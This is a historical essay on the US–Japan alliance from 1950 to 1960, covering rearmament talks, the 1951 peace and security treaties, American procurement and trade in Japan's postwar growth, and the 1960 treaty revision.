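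The Socialists wanted unarmed neutrality. In January 1951, days before Dulles arrived, their congress elected Suzuki Mosaburo chairman and came out against rearmament. The party had already called for neutrality, a peace treaty with all of Japan's former enemies, including the communist ones, and an end to foreign bases. It split that October over the peace treaty. Its left wing, which opposed both the peace treaty and the security treaty, won 54 seats in the lower house in 1952 and 72 in 1953, so Yoshida could point to its growing support.

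Several historians, including Kenneth Pyle, write that Yoshida secretly used a go-between to ask Suzuki and another Socialist, Katsumata Seiichi, to stage demonstrations against rearmament while Dulles was in Tokyo. The evidence is weak, because the story appears to depend on later recollections rather than documents from 1951. The story is plausible, given how differently Yoshida spoke about bases in public and in private. But the Socialists had just made opposition to rearmament party policy, so they would probably have protested anyway.

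Pressure from the right had a clearer effect. Yoshida's Liberals lost their majority in the April 1953 election, so he needed other conservatives' votes. That September he agreed with Shigemitsu Mamoru, the leader of the Progressive Party, to turn the National Safety Force into a self-defence force that would resist direct invasion. Ikeda opened talks in Washington about a week later.

### The Ikeda–Robertson talks, October 1953

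Ikeda, by then Yoshida's personal representative, met Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, several times that October. According to the State Department's *United States Minutes of the Third Session of the Ikeda-Robertson Talks*, Charles Sullivan of the Defense Department asked for ten divisions with 325,000 ground troops by July 1956. The Safety Force had about 110,000 men at the time. Sullivan also outlined an air force of about 800 planes, including reserves. He said ground troops were the priority because the United States would keep large air and naval forces in the region but might have no large ground force available once its troops left Korea.

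Ikeda replied on 13 October with what he called a personal study. The State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Japan* summarises his figures as 180,000 ground troops in three years, and 210 vessels and 518 aircraft in five.

Both plans had ten divisions, but they differed in the "division slice", the soldiers in a division plus its share of support troops. Ikeda pointed out that the American total implied 32,500 men per division, while Japanese planners thought 18,600 enough. Sullivan mentioned a figure of just over 17,000 for Japan, which is hard to reconcile with his total. Ikeda was less reluctant about the navy. He proposed 31,300 sailors, compared with 13,500 in Sullivan's immediate programme, though Sullivan had left Japan to suggest the long-range plan.

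Robertson remarked that South Korea, with 20 million people, had 17 divisions and wanted more. On 19 October Ikeda said that Japan would discuss going above 180,000 troops in return for economic aid. Three days later, according to a second State Department telegram, the Americans proposed a tentative goal of 325,000 to 350,000 men and a defence budget of 200 billion yen for the next fiscal year, about a fifth of the national budget. They also asked for 24,000 more troops before the current fiscal year ended in March.

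Ikeda's staff firmly rejected any increase that year because it would need a supplementary budget. They repeated an offer of 24,000 for the following year and said 200 billion yen was too high. The State Department told its embassy that the Americans had expressed "serious disappointment".

| Subject | What the Americans ordered or asked for | What Japan accepted or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Police Reserve, July 1950 | 75,000 men | 75,000, as ordered |
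| New forces, early 1951 | A "token contribution", with no figure | 50,000 men on land and at sea |
| Ground-force goal, October 1953 | 325,000 to 350,000 men | 180,000 men in three years |
| Growth in the year to March 1954 | 24,000 men | None |

The two sides still had to decide what to put in writing. The State Department asked its embassy to rank four options. State Department papers show that the embassy preferred to leave out any troop figure, because writing down 180,000 would commit the United States to a ceiling. Foreign Minister Okazaki Katsuo was already telling a Diet committee that Ikeda had submitted no rearmament plan. The joint statement of 30 October therefore gave no figure, which allowed Yoshida to avoid a public promise and Washington to keep its higher goal for later.

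### Military aid and the Self-Defense Forces

On 8 March 1954 Japan and the United States signed a Mutual Defense Assistance Agreement, under which the United States supplied military equipment. In return, Japan promised to develop its defences as far as its resources and its political and economic stability allowed. Yoshida could cite that condition whenever he thought a request too large. Japan formed the Self-Defense Forces on 1 July with 130,000 ground troops, 20,000 more than the Safety Force had. The upper house had passed a resolution a month earlier against sending them abroad.

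In August 1954 the American embassy reported that Japan meant to "wring out of this relationship every possible advantage at the minimum cost" (quoted in Sugita). American officials nevertheless moved towards Yoshida's position. In April 1955, four months after Yoshida's fall, Robertson (1955), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, urged Dulles to support a draft policy of not pressing Japan for larger forces at the expense of its political and economic stability. The authorised strength of Japan's ground forces did not reach 180,000 until the 1970s.

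## The San Francisco settlement and the unequal treaty of 1951

On 8 September 1951, in San Francisco, Japan signed a peace treaty with most of its wartime enemies and then a security treaty with the United States alone. The peace treaty ended the occupation, and the security treaty let American troops stay. Both took effect on 28 April 1952.

The United States required bases in Japan in return for the peace treaty, a condition set out in NSC 60/1 in September 1950. As occupiers, American forces could operate freely throughout Japan, and in 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a treaty premature. Sugita writes that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson was delighted when Dulles telephoned him in the summer of 1950 to describe a draft with unlimited base rights. Sugita thinks MacArthur dropped his objection to bases because he saw that Washington would not otherwise end the occupation in the foreseeable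 future.

### The terms of the peace

The *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951; "The World and Japan" Database) recognised the full sovereignty of the Japanese people over Japan. Japan renounced Korea, Taiwan, the Kurile Islands and southern Sakhalin, accepted the verdicts of the war crimes courts, and left Okinawa under American rule. Occupation troops had to leave within ninety days, but foreign forces could remain by agreement with Japan. The treaty put no limit on Japanese industry or rearmament. For four years Japan had to give each Allied country's goods its lowest tariffs, but only if that country did the same for Japanese goods.

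The treaty stated that Japan should pay reparations for the damage it had done but could not afford to pay in full. Countries that Japan had occupied could negotiate for Japanese labour, for example by sending raw materials for Japanese factories to process free of charge. The Allies could also keep most of the Japanese property on their own territory, but they waived almost all other claims.

In *John Foster Dulles's Speech at the San Francisco Peace Conference*, Dulles (1951) conservatively estimated total reparations claims against Japan at $100 billion. He said the United States had covered a $2 billion shortfall in what Japan needed for essential imports since the surrender, so American taxpayers would indirectly have paid any cash reparations. He also argued that such reparations would ruin Japan's credit and leave its people open to demagogues. The Philippines and Indonesia had pressed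 for more, and Dulles admitted that such pressure had made the treaty fairer than his first draft.

### Who did not sign

Japan, the United States and 47 other Allied countries signed the peace treaty. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia attended but refused to sign, and India, Burma and Yugoslavia stayed away. The settlement left out China and Korea, the two countries with the longest experience of Japanese invasion or rule. Neither Chinese government attended, because Britain had recognised the communists in Beijing while the United States still recognised the Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan. Dulles said China could have peace on the same terms later. South Korea was excluded on the grounds that Korea had never been at war with Japan.

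Many Japanese academics had backed the Socialists' call for an "overall peace", a treaty with all of Japan's former enemies. They feared that a peace with only the Western side would make Japan a party to the Cold War and cut it off from China. In May 1950, Yoshida accused one of them, University of Tokyo president Nambara Shigeru, of twisting scholarship to please the public.

Yoshida replied that waiting for Washington and Moscow to agree would prolong the occupation. The evidence supports him. The Soviet Union had insisted since 1947 on drafting the treaty in a council where it had a veto, and by 1951 American and Chinese troops were fighting each other in Korea. But his critics were right about the consequences, since Japan did not restore relations with Moscow until 1956 or with Beijing until 1972. The Socialists' right wing eventually accepted the peace treaty but still opposed the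 security treaty, although Washington had never offered the first without the second.

### The security treaty, clause by clause

The *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951), in "The World and Japan" Database, has a preamble and five articles. In the preamble, Japan "desires" American forces as a "provisional arrangement" because it is disarmed. The United States is "presently willing" to keep some forces in Japan and expects Japan to take on more of its own defence.

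Article I of the security treaty gave the United States the right to station land, sea and air forces "in and about Japan". It said these forces "may be utilized" to protect Japan from attack, but did not oblige the United States to use them. *An Unequal Agreement*, Kaji's study of the Diet's debates on the treaty, reports that Japanese negotiators had tried several times to get a firm commitment. American officials felt bound by the Vandenberg Resolution, in which the Senate had limited such commitments to countries offering "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". In February 1951 Dulles told his staff that the United States could promise more once Japan had amended its constitution and could pledge a certain number of divisions by a certain date.

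Yoshida's slow rearmament therefore gave the Americans a reason to withhold a written guarantee. The delay was deliberate. In October 1950 he told his advisers that Japan would in fact rearm, but that until it had a treaty "we'll take the position that we don't want to rearm".

Yoshida argued in the Diet that the United States was in practice committed to defending Japan, since American troops stationed there would almost certainly fight back if an invader attacked them. This was a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it held only while the troops were in Japan, and the treaty allowed the United States to keep them there without requiring it to.

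Article I also let the United States use the same forces to maintain peace and security "in the Far East". An early draft in the State Department files had described them as "solely for the defense of Japan". Under the final wording, American forces could fight elsewhere in Asia from Japanese bases without consulting Japan. Kiuchi Shiro, an opposition member, raised the risk of entrapment when he asked whether this might bring an attack on the bases. Nishimura Kumao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Treaties Bureau, replied that consultation would follow naturally from the spirit of the treaty, but the two governments had not arranged any. In notes exchanged on the day of signature, Japan also agreed to go on supporting the United Nations forces in Korea.

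Under the last part of the article, American troops could help put down "large-scale internal riots and disturbances" instigated by an outside power if Japan asked. Yoshida's government wanted this help because its police were weak. Ashida replied that a country relying on foreign troops for internal order was essentially a protectorate. Nishimura pointed out that Acheson had interpreted the North Atlantic Treaty, the founding treaty of NATO, as covering revolts directed from abroad. Okada Soji, a left-wing Socialist, objected that NATO's members had not written this into their treaty, and Nishimura conceded that Japan had not set a good precedent.

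Article II barred Japan from granting any other country bases or transit for troops without American consent. Nishimura again cited NATO, whose members promise not to make conflicting agreements. Kaji considers this a clear rebuttal, but the comparison is weak because the NATO promise binds every member, while Article II bound only Japan.

Article III left the conditions for American forces to later agreements between the two governments. Under Article IV the treaty would expire only when both governments thought that the United Nations or some other arrangement could keep the peace around Japan. Japan therefore could not end it without American agreement. The government kept repeating that the treaty was provisional. Even Morishima Goro, speaking in its favour for Yoshida's own party, called it only the "next best" thing. (Article V dealt with ratification.)

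### The Administrative Agreement

The Diet debated the security treaty in the autumn of 1951, before the agreement on how American forces would live and operate in Japan was ready. The two governments signed that agreement in Tokyo on 28 February 1952. "The World and Japan" Database's *Administrative Agreement under Article III of the Security Treaty* (1952) left the choice of bases to a Joint Committee with one representative from each side, and listed none itself. It gave the United States all the powers it needed to run and defend the sites the committee agreed on. American personnel needed no passports or visas, and their official ships and aircraft were exempt from harbour and landing fees.

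Japan provided the land free and contributed $155 million a year in yen (about 56 billion yen at the official rate) towards transport, services and supplies. The United States paid the remaining costs of its forces. The two governments would consult immediately if fighting broke out or threatened in "the Japan area", but this commitment did not cover American operations further away.

The rules on crime caused the most resentment. American military courts had exclusive jurisdiction over any offence committed in Japan by American service members, civilian staff or their families, on or off duty and on or off base. Japanese police could arrest offenders outside the bases but had to hand them over at once. Japan could ask the United States to waive its jurisdiction in important cases, but the United States promised only to consider such requests sympathetically.

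The agreement allowed Japan to choose rules similar to those in NATO's status of forces agreement once that agreement took effect for the United States. Japan did so in a protocol signed in September 1953, which on paper gave it the same rights as America's European allies. American authorities kept the first claim to try offences committed on duty or against other Americans, and Japanese courts gained the first claim in most other cases.

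### Yoshida's letter on China

*In the Shadow of the Monolith* (Braddick, 2016) shows that Yoshida expected communist China and the Soviet Union to fall out. He thought trade with China would speed the split, and in 1949 he told an American journalist that he would do business with China whether it was "red, white or green".

In June 1951 Dulles and the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, agreed to let Japan decide, once it was independent, which Chinese government to deal with. Dulles recorded in *Memorandum by John Foster Dulles, Consultant to the Secretary of State* that the British cabinet had at first rejected this formula because it thought Japan would inevitably follow the United States. That October Yoshida said he would like to open an office in Shanghai and would welcome a Chinese trade office in Tokyo. His remarks alarmed American senators who supported the Nationalists,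 and the peace treaty still needed the Senate's approval.

Dulles returned to Tokyo in December with two senators. On 13 December he told Yoshida what Japan might usefully declare. He also handed over a draft letter, which is in the State Department files. The final version, *Yoshida Letter on Peace with the Republic of China* (Yoshida, 1951), is dated 24 December. In it Yoshida promised to make a treaty with the Nationalists as soon as he legally could, covering the territory they held then or might hold later. He also wrote that Japan had "no intention to conclude a bilateral Treaty" with the communist government. According to Braddick, Yoshida's only contribution to the text was a reference to the Sino-Soviet alliance as a threat to Japan, though the alliance had never much worried him.

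The letter probably kept the Senate from attaching an awkward reservation to the peace treaty. In March 1952 senators voted 48 to 29 against the reservation, which defined "China" as the Nationalist government, and Dulles told Acheson that it would have passed without Yoshida's decision. Japan signed its treaty with Taipei on 28 April, the day the occupation ended.

In his memorandum, Dulles presented the decision as Japan's own, with some justification. Yoshida had told the Americans in May 1951 that he did not want Beijing to sign the peace treaty, and in August that he did not intend to make a separate treaty with it. In December he gave up the chance to stay uncommitted and keep working relations with both governments. He made the promise to Dulles, who had supplied the draft, while Japan was still under occupation. The public did not share the preference for Taipei. In a newspaper poll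 in May 1952, 57 per cent favoured normal relations with the mainland and 11 per cent opposed them.

The letter's effect on trade is harder to measure. Japan's exports to mainland China fell from $19.6 million in 1950 to $5.8 million in 1951 and $0.6 million in 1952, but most of the fall followed an American embargo of December 1950, a year before the letter. Even before the embargo, in 1949, China took only 0.6 per cent of Japanese exports, compared with an average of about a fifth in the 1930s. Yoshida therefore gave up little existing trade, and mostly the hope of recovering that earlier market.

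The letter committed Yoshida to continuing the United Nations measures against China. In September 1952 Japan joined COCOM, the American-led body that controlled strategic exports to communist countries. Japan had wanted the same rules as Western Europe, but the Americans insisted on stricter assurances and agreed to relax them only in March 1954. Robert Murphy, the American ambassador, suspected that Japanese officials might be talking about China partly to obtain more economic aid.

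### Whether Japan had a choice

At San Francisco, Dulles called it "palpably absurd" to think that anyone had coerced Japan into the security treaty. Yoshida had offered bases in 1950, but American troops were already in Japan and would have stayed as occupiers if he had refused. He could choose only whether to accept them with independence or without it. The other options for defending Japan were poor. The Soviet Union could veto action by the United Nations Security Council, building a large enough Japanese army would have taken years and a great deal of money, and unarmed neutrality depended on the goodwill of both superpowers.

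This defence justifies having American bases better than it justifies the clauses on riots, third powers and expiry. Some historians, including Toyoshita Narahiko, blame the inequality on poor Japanese negotiating. Nishimura blamed Article 9, Japan's military weakness and the Americans' attitude as occupiers. That attitude probably mattered a good deal, because in 1960 the United States agreed to a more equal treaty even though Japan had not amended its constitution.

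Critics called Japan semi-sovereign. The communist Yonehara Itaru compared the security treaty to the one under which Japan had stationed its army in Manchukuo, its puppet state in Manchuria. On the right, Shigemitsu called for revision of the "unequal treaty" in November 1952. The phrase recalled the treaties of the 1850s, which had exempted Westerners in Japan from Japanese courts until 1899. The charge of inequality was fair on jurisdiction, the use of the bases and policy towards China. Calling Japan a protectorate went too far, since a protectorate could hardly have turned down troop increases, as Ikeda did in 1953.

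Yoshida called the security treaty Japan's key to rejoining other nations "as a sovereign equal" and dismissed objections in the Diet as quibbles. In October 1951 Nakasone Yasuhiro, a young conservative who became prime minister in 1982, pressed him to commit to the self-help the U.S. Senate required so that Japan could earn an equal treaty. Yoshida replied that the treaty was not one-sided and, when Nakasone persisted, said he would consider his opinion.

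## American procurement, markets and technology in Japan's recovery, 1949–1973

Japan still depended on American money when it accepted the unequal treaty. Its economy then grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1956 to 1958, and by more than 10 per cent in eight of the twelve years from 1959 to 1970. The alliance brought in dollars and foreign technology, gave Japanese exporters a rich market and let Japan spend little on defence. Scholars disagree about how much of the growth these benefits explain.

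### The Dodge Line and the exchange rate

Joseph Dodge meant his balanced budget of 1949 to stop inflation. According to Sugita, it had to cover the main budget, the government's special accounts, other state institutions and local authorities. Ministries therefore could not hide a deficit by moving it from one account to another. Inflation fell almost immediately. In April the occupation replaced exchange rates that had varied by product with a single rate of 360 yen to the dollar.

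This policy, the Dodge Line, was hard on companies that had relied on subsidies and easy credit. Toyota, then mainly a truck maker, nearly went bankrupt. Ikeda called Japan "a green-house economy" and thought some of the windows needed breaking. Production still kept recovering. An index in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982), a history of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, shows industrial output rising by about a quarter in 1949 and nearly as much in 1950.

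Japan kept the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar until the dollar crisis of 1971. As Japanese factories became much more productive, the fixed rate made their goods increasingly competitive abroad.

### Dollars from the Korean War

After the Korean War began, American forces bought trucks, sacks, barbed wire and repairs in Japan. The Japanese called this "special procurement", a term that came to cover most foreign-currency spending by foreign forces in Japan, as well as American aid money spent on Japanese goods. *Japan's Special Procurement in the 1950s and the Cold War Structure* (Chung, 2020) gives the annual figures, mostly from trade ministry surveys.

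| Year | Supplies and services for US forces ($ million) | Yen for American troops' personal spending ($ million) | Purchases with aid funds ($ million) | Total, including smaller items ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 38 | 110 | – | 149 |
| 1951 | 337 | 222 | 12 | 592 |
| 1952 | 504 | 271 | 16 | 824 |
| 1953 | 456 | 301 | 19 | 809 |
| 1954 | 246 | 293 | 16 | 596 |
| 1955 | 194 | 276 | 71 | 557 |
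| 1956 | 187 | 274 | 124 | 595 |
| 1957 | 155 | 259 | 128 | 549 |
| 1958 | 163 | 208 | 101 | 482 |
| 1959 | 131 | 210 | 111 | 471 |
| 1960 | 173 | 216 | 147 | 542 |
| 1961 | 187 | 183 | 74 | 446 |

American procurement in 1951 equalled about 44 per cent of Japan's exports of nearly $1.4 billion that year. Japan's Ministry of Finance puts the share lower, at 25 per cent in 1951 and 35 per cent in 1952, probably because it counts fewer kinds of spending.

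Procurement continued after the armistice of July 1953, averaging about $530 million a year from 1954 to 1961. For most of that time the largest item was the yen that American troops bought for themselves and their families, so the bases that many Japanese resented were also one of the country's main sources of dollars. Purchases made with American aid funds were mostly of goods for other aid recipients, such as South Korea and Taiwan. Chung sees procurement as Japan's reward for serving as the rear supply base of American strategy in Asia. He adds that Japan's wartime orders came at the expense of Korea, which suffered immeasurable losses.

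Trucks were the largest single item in the first year of the Korean War, at $22.7 million, and the orders helped Toyota recover. Truck orders almost stopped the following year, but American forces kept paying Japanese workshops to repair vehicles, spending a total of $67 million by the end of 1953.

The dollars mattered because Japan had to import most of its raw materials and much of its food. Whenever the economy grew quickly, imports outran exports and drained the country's foreign currency reserves. The government then had to slow the economy, as it did in 1953 and 1957. The economic historian Nakamura Takafusa argued that procurement raised this limit on growth. Kosai Yutaka, another economist whom Chung discusses, thought that without procurement Japan would have had to devalue the yen or cut demand, and could not have helped industry to modernise.

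*Japan's Postwar Economy*, which Cohen wrote in the late 1950s, reports that Japan's imports exceeded its exports by a total of $6.0 billion from 1946 to 1956. American aid of $2.1 billion, mostly food and materials during the occupation, and procurement of $4.1 billion just covered this gap.

Yonezawa Yoshie estimated the effect on output with an input-output model, which traces how an order for one industry's goods leads to further orders for its suppliers. In Chung's summary, she found that output in 1951 would have been about 6 per cent lower if the war had never happened, and 5 per cent lower if other countries had received the orders. The economy grew by 12 per cent that year, so procurement accounted for roughly half of its growth. The model leaves out the ceiling on imports, so it may understate the benefit.

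### Entry to the American market

Procurement would not last, and Japan needed export markets, so the United States pushed for it to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members give each other their lowest tariffs. *Japan's Entry to G.A.T.T*, a newspaper report from Geneva in September 1953, describes an American proposal to give Japan the full tariff benefits as an associate member without the usual negotiations. The Americans argued that keeping Japan out would drive it to trade with the Soviet Union. Britain, France, Australia and South Africa opposed the plan.

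A year later, the same four countries reportedly abstained when members voted on tariff talks with Japan (*G.A.T.T. Vote on Japan*, The Press, 1954). The United States was also working on three-way deals to encourage countries such as Britain, France and Italy to trade with Japan (*Japan Likely To Enter G.A.T.T*, The Press, 1955).

Japan joined GATT on 10 September 1955, but according to the United Nations, fourteen members invoked Article XXXV, which allowed them to withhold GATT's terms from Japan. *Submission 484 To Cabinet By Menzies*, a paper by Australia's prime minister, explains why this option was attractive. Australia could vote for Japan's entry, as the United States wished, and still refuse to apply the agreement to Japan. It would also gain a little from tariff cuts that others had negotiated with Japan.

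Access to the American market mattered more to Japan than GATT membership. In 1956 the United States bought $543 million of Japanese goods, about 22 per cent of Japan's exports and more than twice as much as any other country. *America's Role in the Making of Japan's Economic Miracle* (Beckley, Horiuchi and Miller, 2018) puts the American share of Japan's exports at more than 30 per cent in the following decade. It also reports that foreign loans to Japan doubled in 1958, mostly through the World Bank, which the United States dominated.

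American industries complained about Japanese competition, and Washington sometimes gave way. In 1956 and 1957 it pressed Japan to accept "voluntary" limits on its exports, which the American ambassador compared to acting with a pistol at one's head. In 1958 makers of stainless-steel cutlery wanted higher tariffs, and the Eisenhower administration suggested that Japan accept a slightly lower export limit instead. American officials had a strategic reason to keep the market open. Ambassador MacArthur warned that, with the China trade largely gone, Japan would have to come to terms with the communist bloc unless it found another outlet for its exports.

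As Johnson argues, domestic demand drove the growth. He thinks that accounts of the boom overrate exports, which averaged about 11 per cent of national output between 1953 and 1972, compared with 21 per cent in Western Europe. But Japanese factories could not have met domestic demand without imported oil, ore and cotton, and exports had to pay for more of these as American procurement declined.

### Buying foreign technology

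Japan also imported almost all the technology for its basic and fast-growing industries, most of it American. Under the Foreign Investment Law of 1950, a Japanese company needed government approval to license a foreign patent or process. It also needed foreign currency to pay for the licence. According to *The Foreign Exchange Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan*, the government concentrated the country's foreign currency in official hands and authorised banks. From January 1950 it drew up a regular budget for spending this currency.

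The trade ministry, MITI, used these powers to control what came in. According to Johnson, the ministry and its advisory committees first decided whether they wanted to develop the industry and whether the time was right. MITI then pressed the foreign owner to lower the royalty or change other terms. Since MITI could refuse permission to every Japanese company, a foreign seller had little chance of playing them off against each other. MITI also examined joint venture proposals and often changed their terms. Because direct investment was so difficult, licensing was often the most practical way for an American company to make money in Japan.

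The screening could delay good ideas. In 1953 a small Tokyo company, later called Sony, agreed to license the transistor from the American firm Western Electric for an advance of $25,000. MITI doubted that so small a company could use the technology and took months to let it send the dollars abroad. The company began selling its first transistor radio in 1955.

Critics called this transfer of technology a "free ride". Johnson rejects the term because Japan paid for its licences and needed an elaborate system to choose and use them, though he concedes that the prices were low by later standards. American companies might well have sold licences to a neutral Japan too, but the US government would probably have been less patient with it for buying American patents while keeping American investors out.

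### The arms industry that business leaders wanted

Some business leaders thought Japan should make weapons. In September 1951 Ishikawa Ichiro, president of the big-business federation Keidanren, publicly called for a domestic arms industry. MITI hoped American subsidies for munitions would bring exports and new technology. The United States allowed Japan to make weapons again in March 1952, and two months later American forces began to order finished weapons, mostly shells. Contracts for arms and parts quadrupled to $64 million in the year to June 1953.

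In August 1952 Keidanren set up a Defense Production Committee, which assumed from the start that Japan would have thirty divisions within six years. The following year, the Americans asked Ikeda for only ten divisions.

The Finance Ministry and the Bank of Japan opposed the plan because capital was scarce and they thought other industries would use it more productively. Dodge, Yoshida and the bank's governor, Ichimada Hisato, supported them. Ichimada had wanted a policy like Dodge's before Dodge arrived. The rules that had stopped inflation also prevented the government from borrowing to buy weapons. Sugita concludes that balanced budgets and tight money defeated the drive for large-scale rearmament.

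The arms industry also suffered from losing its main customer, the United States. Chung cites research by Arita Fumiko and Nakamura showing that the new American arms orders peaked in 1954 and had almost disappeared by 1955. Large companies such as Komatsu and Kobe Steel then focused on civilian products, which had steadier demand, and kept arms as a sideline. American military aid later paid for some Japanese-built aircraft, destroyers and vehicles, but the remaining arms makers relied mainly on Japan's own Defense Agency. The Finance Ministry would probably have found it much harder to stop the industry if the Americans had kept buying. Without American orders, Japan would have had to pay for the weapons itself, and the ministry controlled the budget.

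### How much the bargain explains

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how low defence spending could have raised growth. Suppose Japan would otherwise have spent an extra 4 per cent of GDP on its forces and invested the money instead. If it takes 3 units of capital to produce 1 more unit of output a year, the extra investment adds 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33 percentage points, to the growth rate. An economy that grows at 9.33 per cent a year rather than 8 per cent is about 28 per cent larger after twenty years:

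(1.0933 ÷ 1.08)²⁰ ≈ 1.28

The calculation assumes that all the money goes into investment. If households spend half of it, growth rises by only 0.67 percentage points and the economy ends up about 13 per cent larger. The calculation also assumes that each new factory is as productive as the last, that there are enough workers and imported materials to run it, and that military spending does nothing for growth. The last two assumptions are doubtful for the 1950s, when Japan repeatedly ran short of the foreign currency it needed for imports and earned some of it from American orders for shells.

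The economists Hugh Patrick and Henry Rosovsky estimated in 1976 that Japan's economy would have been 30 per cent smaller by then if the country had paid for its own defence. Beckley and colleagues note that the two did not explain their method. Under the illustration's assumptions, a 30 per cent loss over twenty years would have required Japan to divert nearly 6 per cent of GDP to defence every year, a heavy burden for a country at peace.

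Johnson calls the effect of low defence spending on Japan's growth "negligible". He argues that Japan was investing more than 30 per cent of its national output, so it could have afforded a larger army without much harm, and that South Korea and Taiwan grew just as fast with very high defence spending. Their experience shows that a country can have both a large army and rapid growth, but they might have grown even faster without the army, and both also received a great deal of American aid. Johnson's argument about investment is more convincing for the 1960s than for the early 1950s, when Japan's Finance Ministry thought capital too scarce to spend on arms.

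Much of the capital came from Japanese households, which saved a larger share of national output than those of any other market economy in peacetime. Poor pensions and welfare, large twice-yearly bonuses and largely tax-free interest on savings accounts all encouraged saving. Deposits at the post office went directly to the Finance Ministry, which could lend them to the industries it favoured. High savings made the bargain more valuable, because money that Japan did not spend on arms was more likely to be invested in factories.

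Labour also helped the recovery, because permanent employees of large companies expected to keep their jobs until their late fifties and so had little reason to resist new machinery. Companies kept some flexibility by hiring temporary workers, who made up 42 per cent of Toyota's workforce in the 1960s. Industrial relations had been much more hostile in the 1950s, and miners at Mitsui's Miike pit were on strike for much of 1960. In the countryside, the occupation's land reform had given former tenants more money to spend and a reason to improve their farms.

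The role of industrial policy is harder to settle. Patrick mainly credited private companies responding to fairly free markets, but he conceded that more labour and capital, and their better use, left more than 40 per cent of output growth unexplained. Johnson argues that MITI's choice of industries made the difference. The unexplained share is weak evidence for any particular cause, including MITI. Japan had also grown quickly before it had American military protection. Its industrial output rose by more than 80 per cent between 1931 and 1934, helped by heavy government borrowing.

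Beckley and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to isolate the effect of the alliance. They date its consolidation to 1958, when the two governments began to negotiate a new security treaty and Washington eased its demands on Japan's defence budget. They built a "synthetic Japan", a weighted average of other countries, so that its income per head followed nearly the same path as Japan's from 1920 to 1957. Austria made up 43 per cent of it, South Korea 18 per cent, Indonesia 16 per cent and the Philippines 13 per cent, with Malaysia and the United States supplying the rest. From 1958 to 1968 Japan's income per head grew by 9.3 per cent a year and synthetic Japan's by 3.6 per cent. By 1968 synthetic Japan was about 40 per cent poorer than Japan.

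They repeated the exercise for each of the 48 other countries in their data, as if something had happened there in 1958. None diverged from its synthetic version as sharply as Japan did, after allowing for how closely the two had matched before 1958. When they moved the turning point to 1951, Japan showed no unusual acceleration. This counts against the popular idea that the Korean War started the boom, although procurement may still have prevented a slump.

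The method can show that Japan did far better than the comparison countries after 1958, but not why, as the three scholars acknowledge. They considered the business cycle, the conservatives' hold on power and calmer labour relations, and judged that none could explain a decade of such growth. But the comparison leaves out savings, investment and education, because most countries lack figures from before 1950. If Japan saved far more than Indonesia or the Philippines, it might have pulled ahead of them in the 1960s under any foreign policy. The alliance, with its bases and procurement, was also already six years old by 1958. Their result is better read as an upper limit on what closer ties with the United States added.

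They also point out that growth fell sharply in 1971, as President Nixon withdrew some of Japan's economic privileges. The timing fits their argument, but by then Japan had caught up with much of the foreign technology it had been buying. In 1973 the price of imported oil also began to climb, from about $3 a barrel to more than $13.

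## The 1960 treaty revision and the Anpo protests

Hatoyama's government tried to replace the unequal treaty within a year of taking office. In August 1955 his foreign minister, Shigemitsu, went to Washington and proposed a mutual defence treaty under which American forces would leave Japan in stages. Dulles refused. He asked whether Japan could send troops abroad if the American island of Guam were attacked, and Shigemitsu had no convincing answer. Kishi, a senior member of Hatoyama's party, sat in on the talks and sought a new treaty himself when he became prime minister in 1957.

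Five years after that refusal, the United States signed a more equal treaty even though Japan still could not send troops to Guam. By then American officials were more worried about losing Japan. In January 1957 an American soldier, William Girard, killed a woman collecting scrap metal on a firing range by firing an empty grenade shell at her. American authorities at first claimed that he had been on duty, which gave them the right to try him. After an outcry they handed him over to a Japanese court, which convicted him but suspended his sentence. Meanwhile, farmers and students were fighting the police over the airfield at Sunagawa.

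According to an editorial note in the State Department papers, the Eisenhower administration feared that election gains by the left would strengthen neutralism and eventually produce a leftist government. In polls cited by the historian Jesty in MIT Visualizing Cultures, support for neutrality rose from 22 per cent in 1950 to 50 per cent in 1959, while support for the American alliance fell from 55 to 26 per cent.

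Kishi and President Eisenhower agreed in June 1957 that the 1951 treaty was transitional. Foreign Minister Fujiyama Aiichiro proposed a general revision in September 1958, then negotiated with Ambassador MacArthur in Tokyo for fifteen months. Kishi signed the new treaty in Washington on 19 January 1960.

### What the new treaty changed

Secretary of State Christian Herter and his officials defended the treaty to senators in June 1960, at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security with Japan* (1960). Graham Parsons, the assistant secretary for the Far East, listed five Japanese complaints about the old treaty. They concerned the use of Japanese bases for combat, weapons, riots, other countries' bases and the lack of any way to end the treaty. The *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) and the notes exchanged with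 it addressed all five, at least on paper.

| Subject | 1951 treaty | 1960 treaty and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of Japan | American forces "may be utilized" for it | Each side would "act to meet the common danger" if someone attacked either of them in territory under Japanese administration |
| Bases for security in the Far East | Allowed, with no duty to consult | Still allowed, but combat operations from Japan need prior consultation, unless they are in defence of Japan |
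| Troops and weapons brought into Japan | For the United States to decide | Major changes need prior consultation |
| Riots in Japan | American troops could help put them down at Japan's request | No such clause |
| Bases for other countries | Only with American consent | No such clause |
| Japan's own forces | An "expectation" that Japan would take on more of its defence | Both sides maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack, subject to their constitutions |
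| Economic relations | Nothing | Both sides seek to end conflict in their economic policies and encourage collaboration |
| Ending the treaty | Only when both governments agree that other arrangements suffice | After ten years, either side may leave on a year's notice |

The promise to defend Japan was not automatic, because each country would act according to its own "constitutional provisions and processes" and its government would decide whether to fight. Herter pointed out that America's other Pacific treaties had similar wording. Still, Japan now had a written commitment, which Yoshida's negotiators had failed to get in 1951.

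The clause on Japan's own forces repeated the Vandenberg Resolution's wording on self-help, which had been an obstacle to a guarantee in 1951. By 1960 the State Department considered a general promise sufficient under Japan's existing constitution.

The economic clause, modelled on one in the North Atlantic Treaty, set no specific tariffs or quotas, but it made trade part of the alliance. This was useful to Japan because the United States, its largest export market, kept asking it to limit its exports.

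The rules on crimes by American personnel stayed the same, because the protocol of 1953 had already brought them into line with NATO's.

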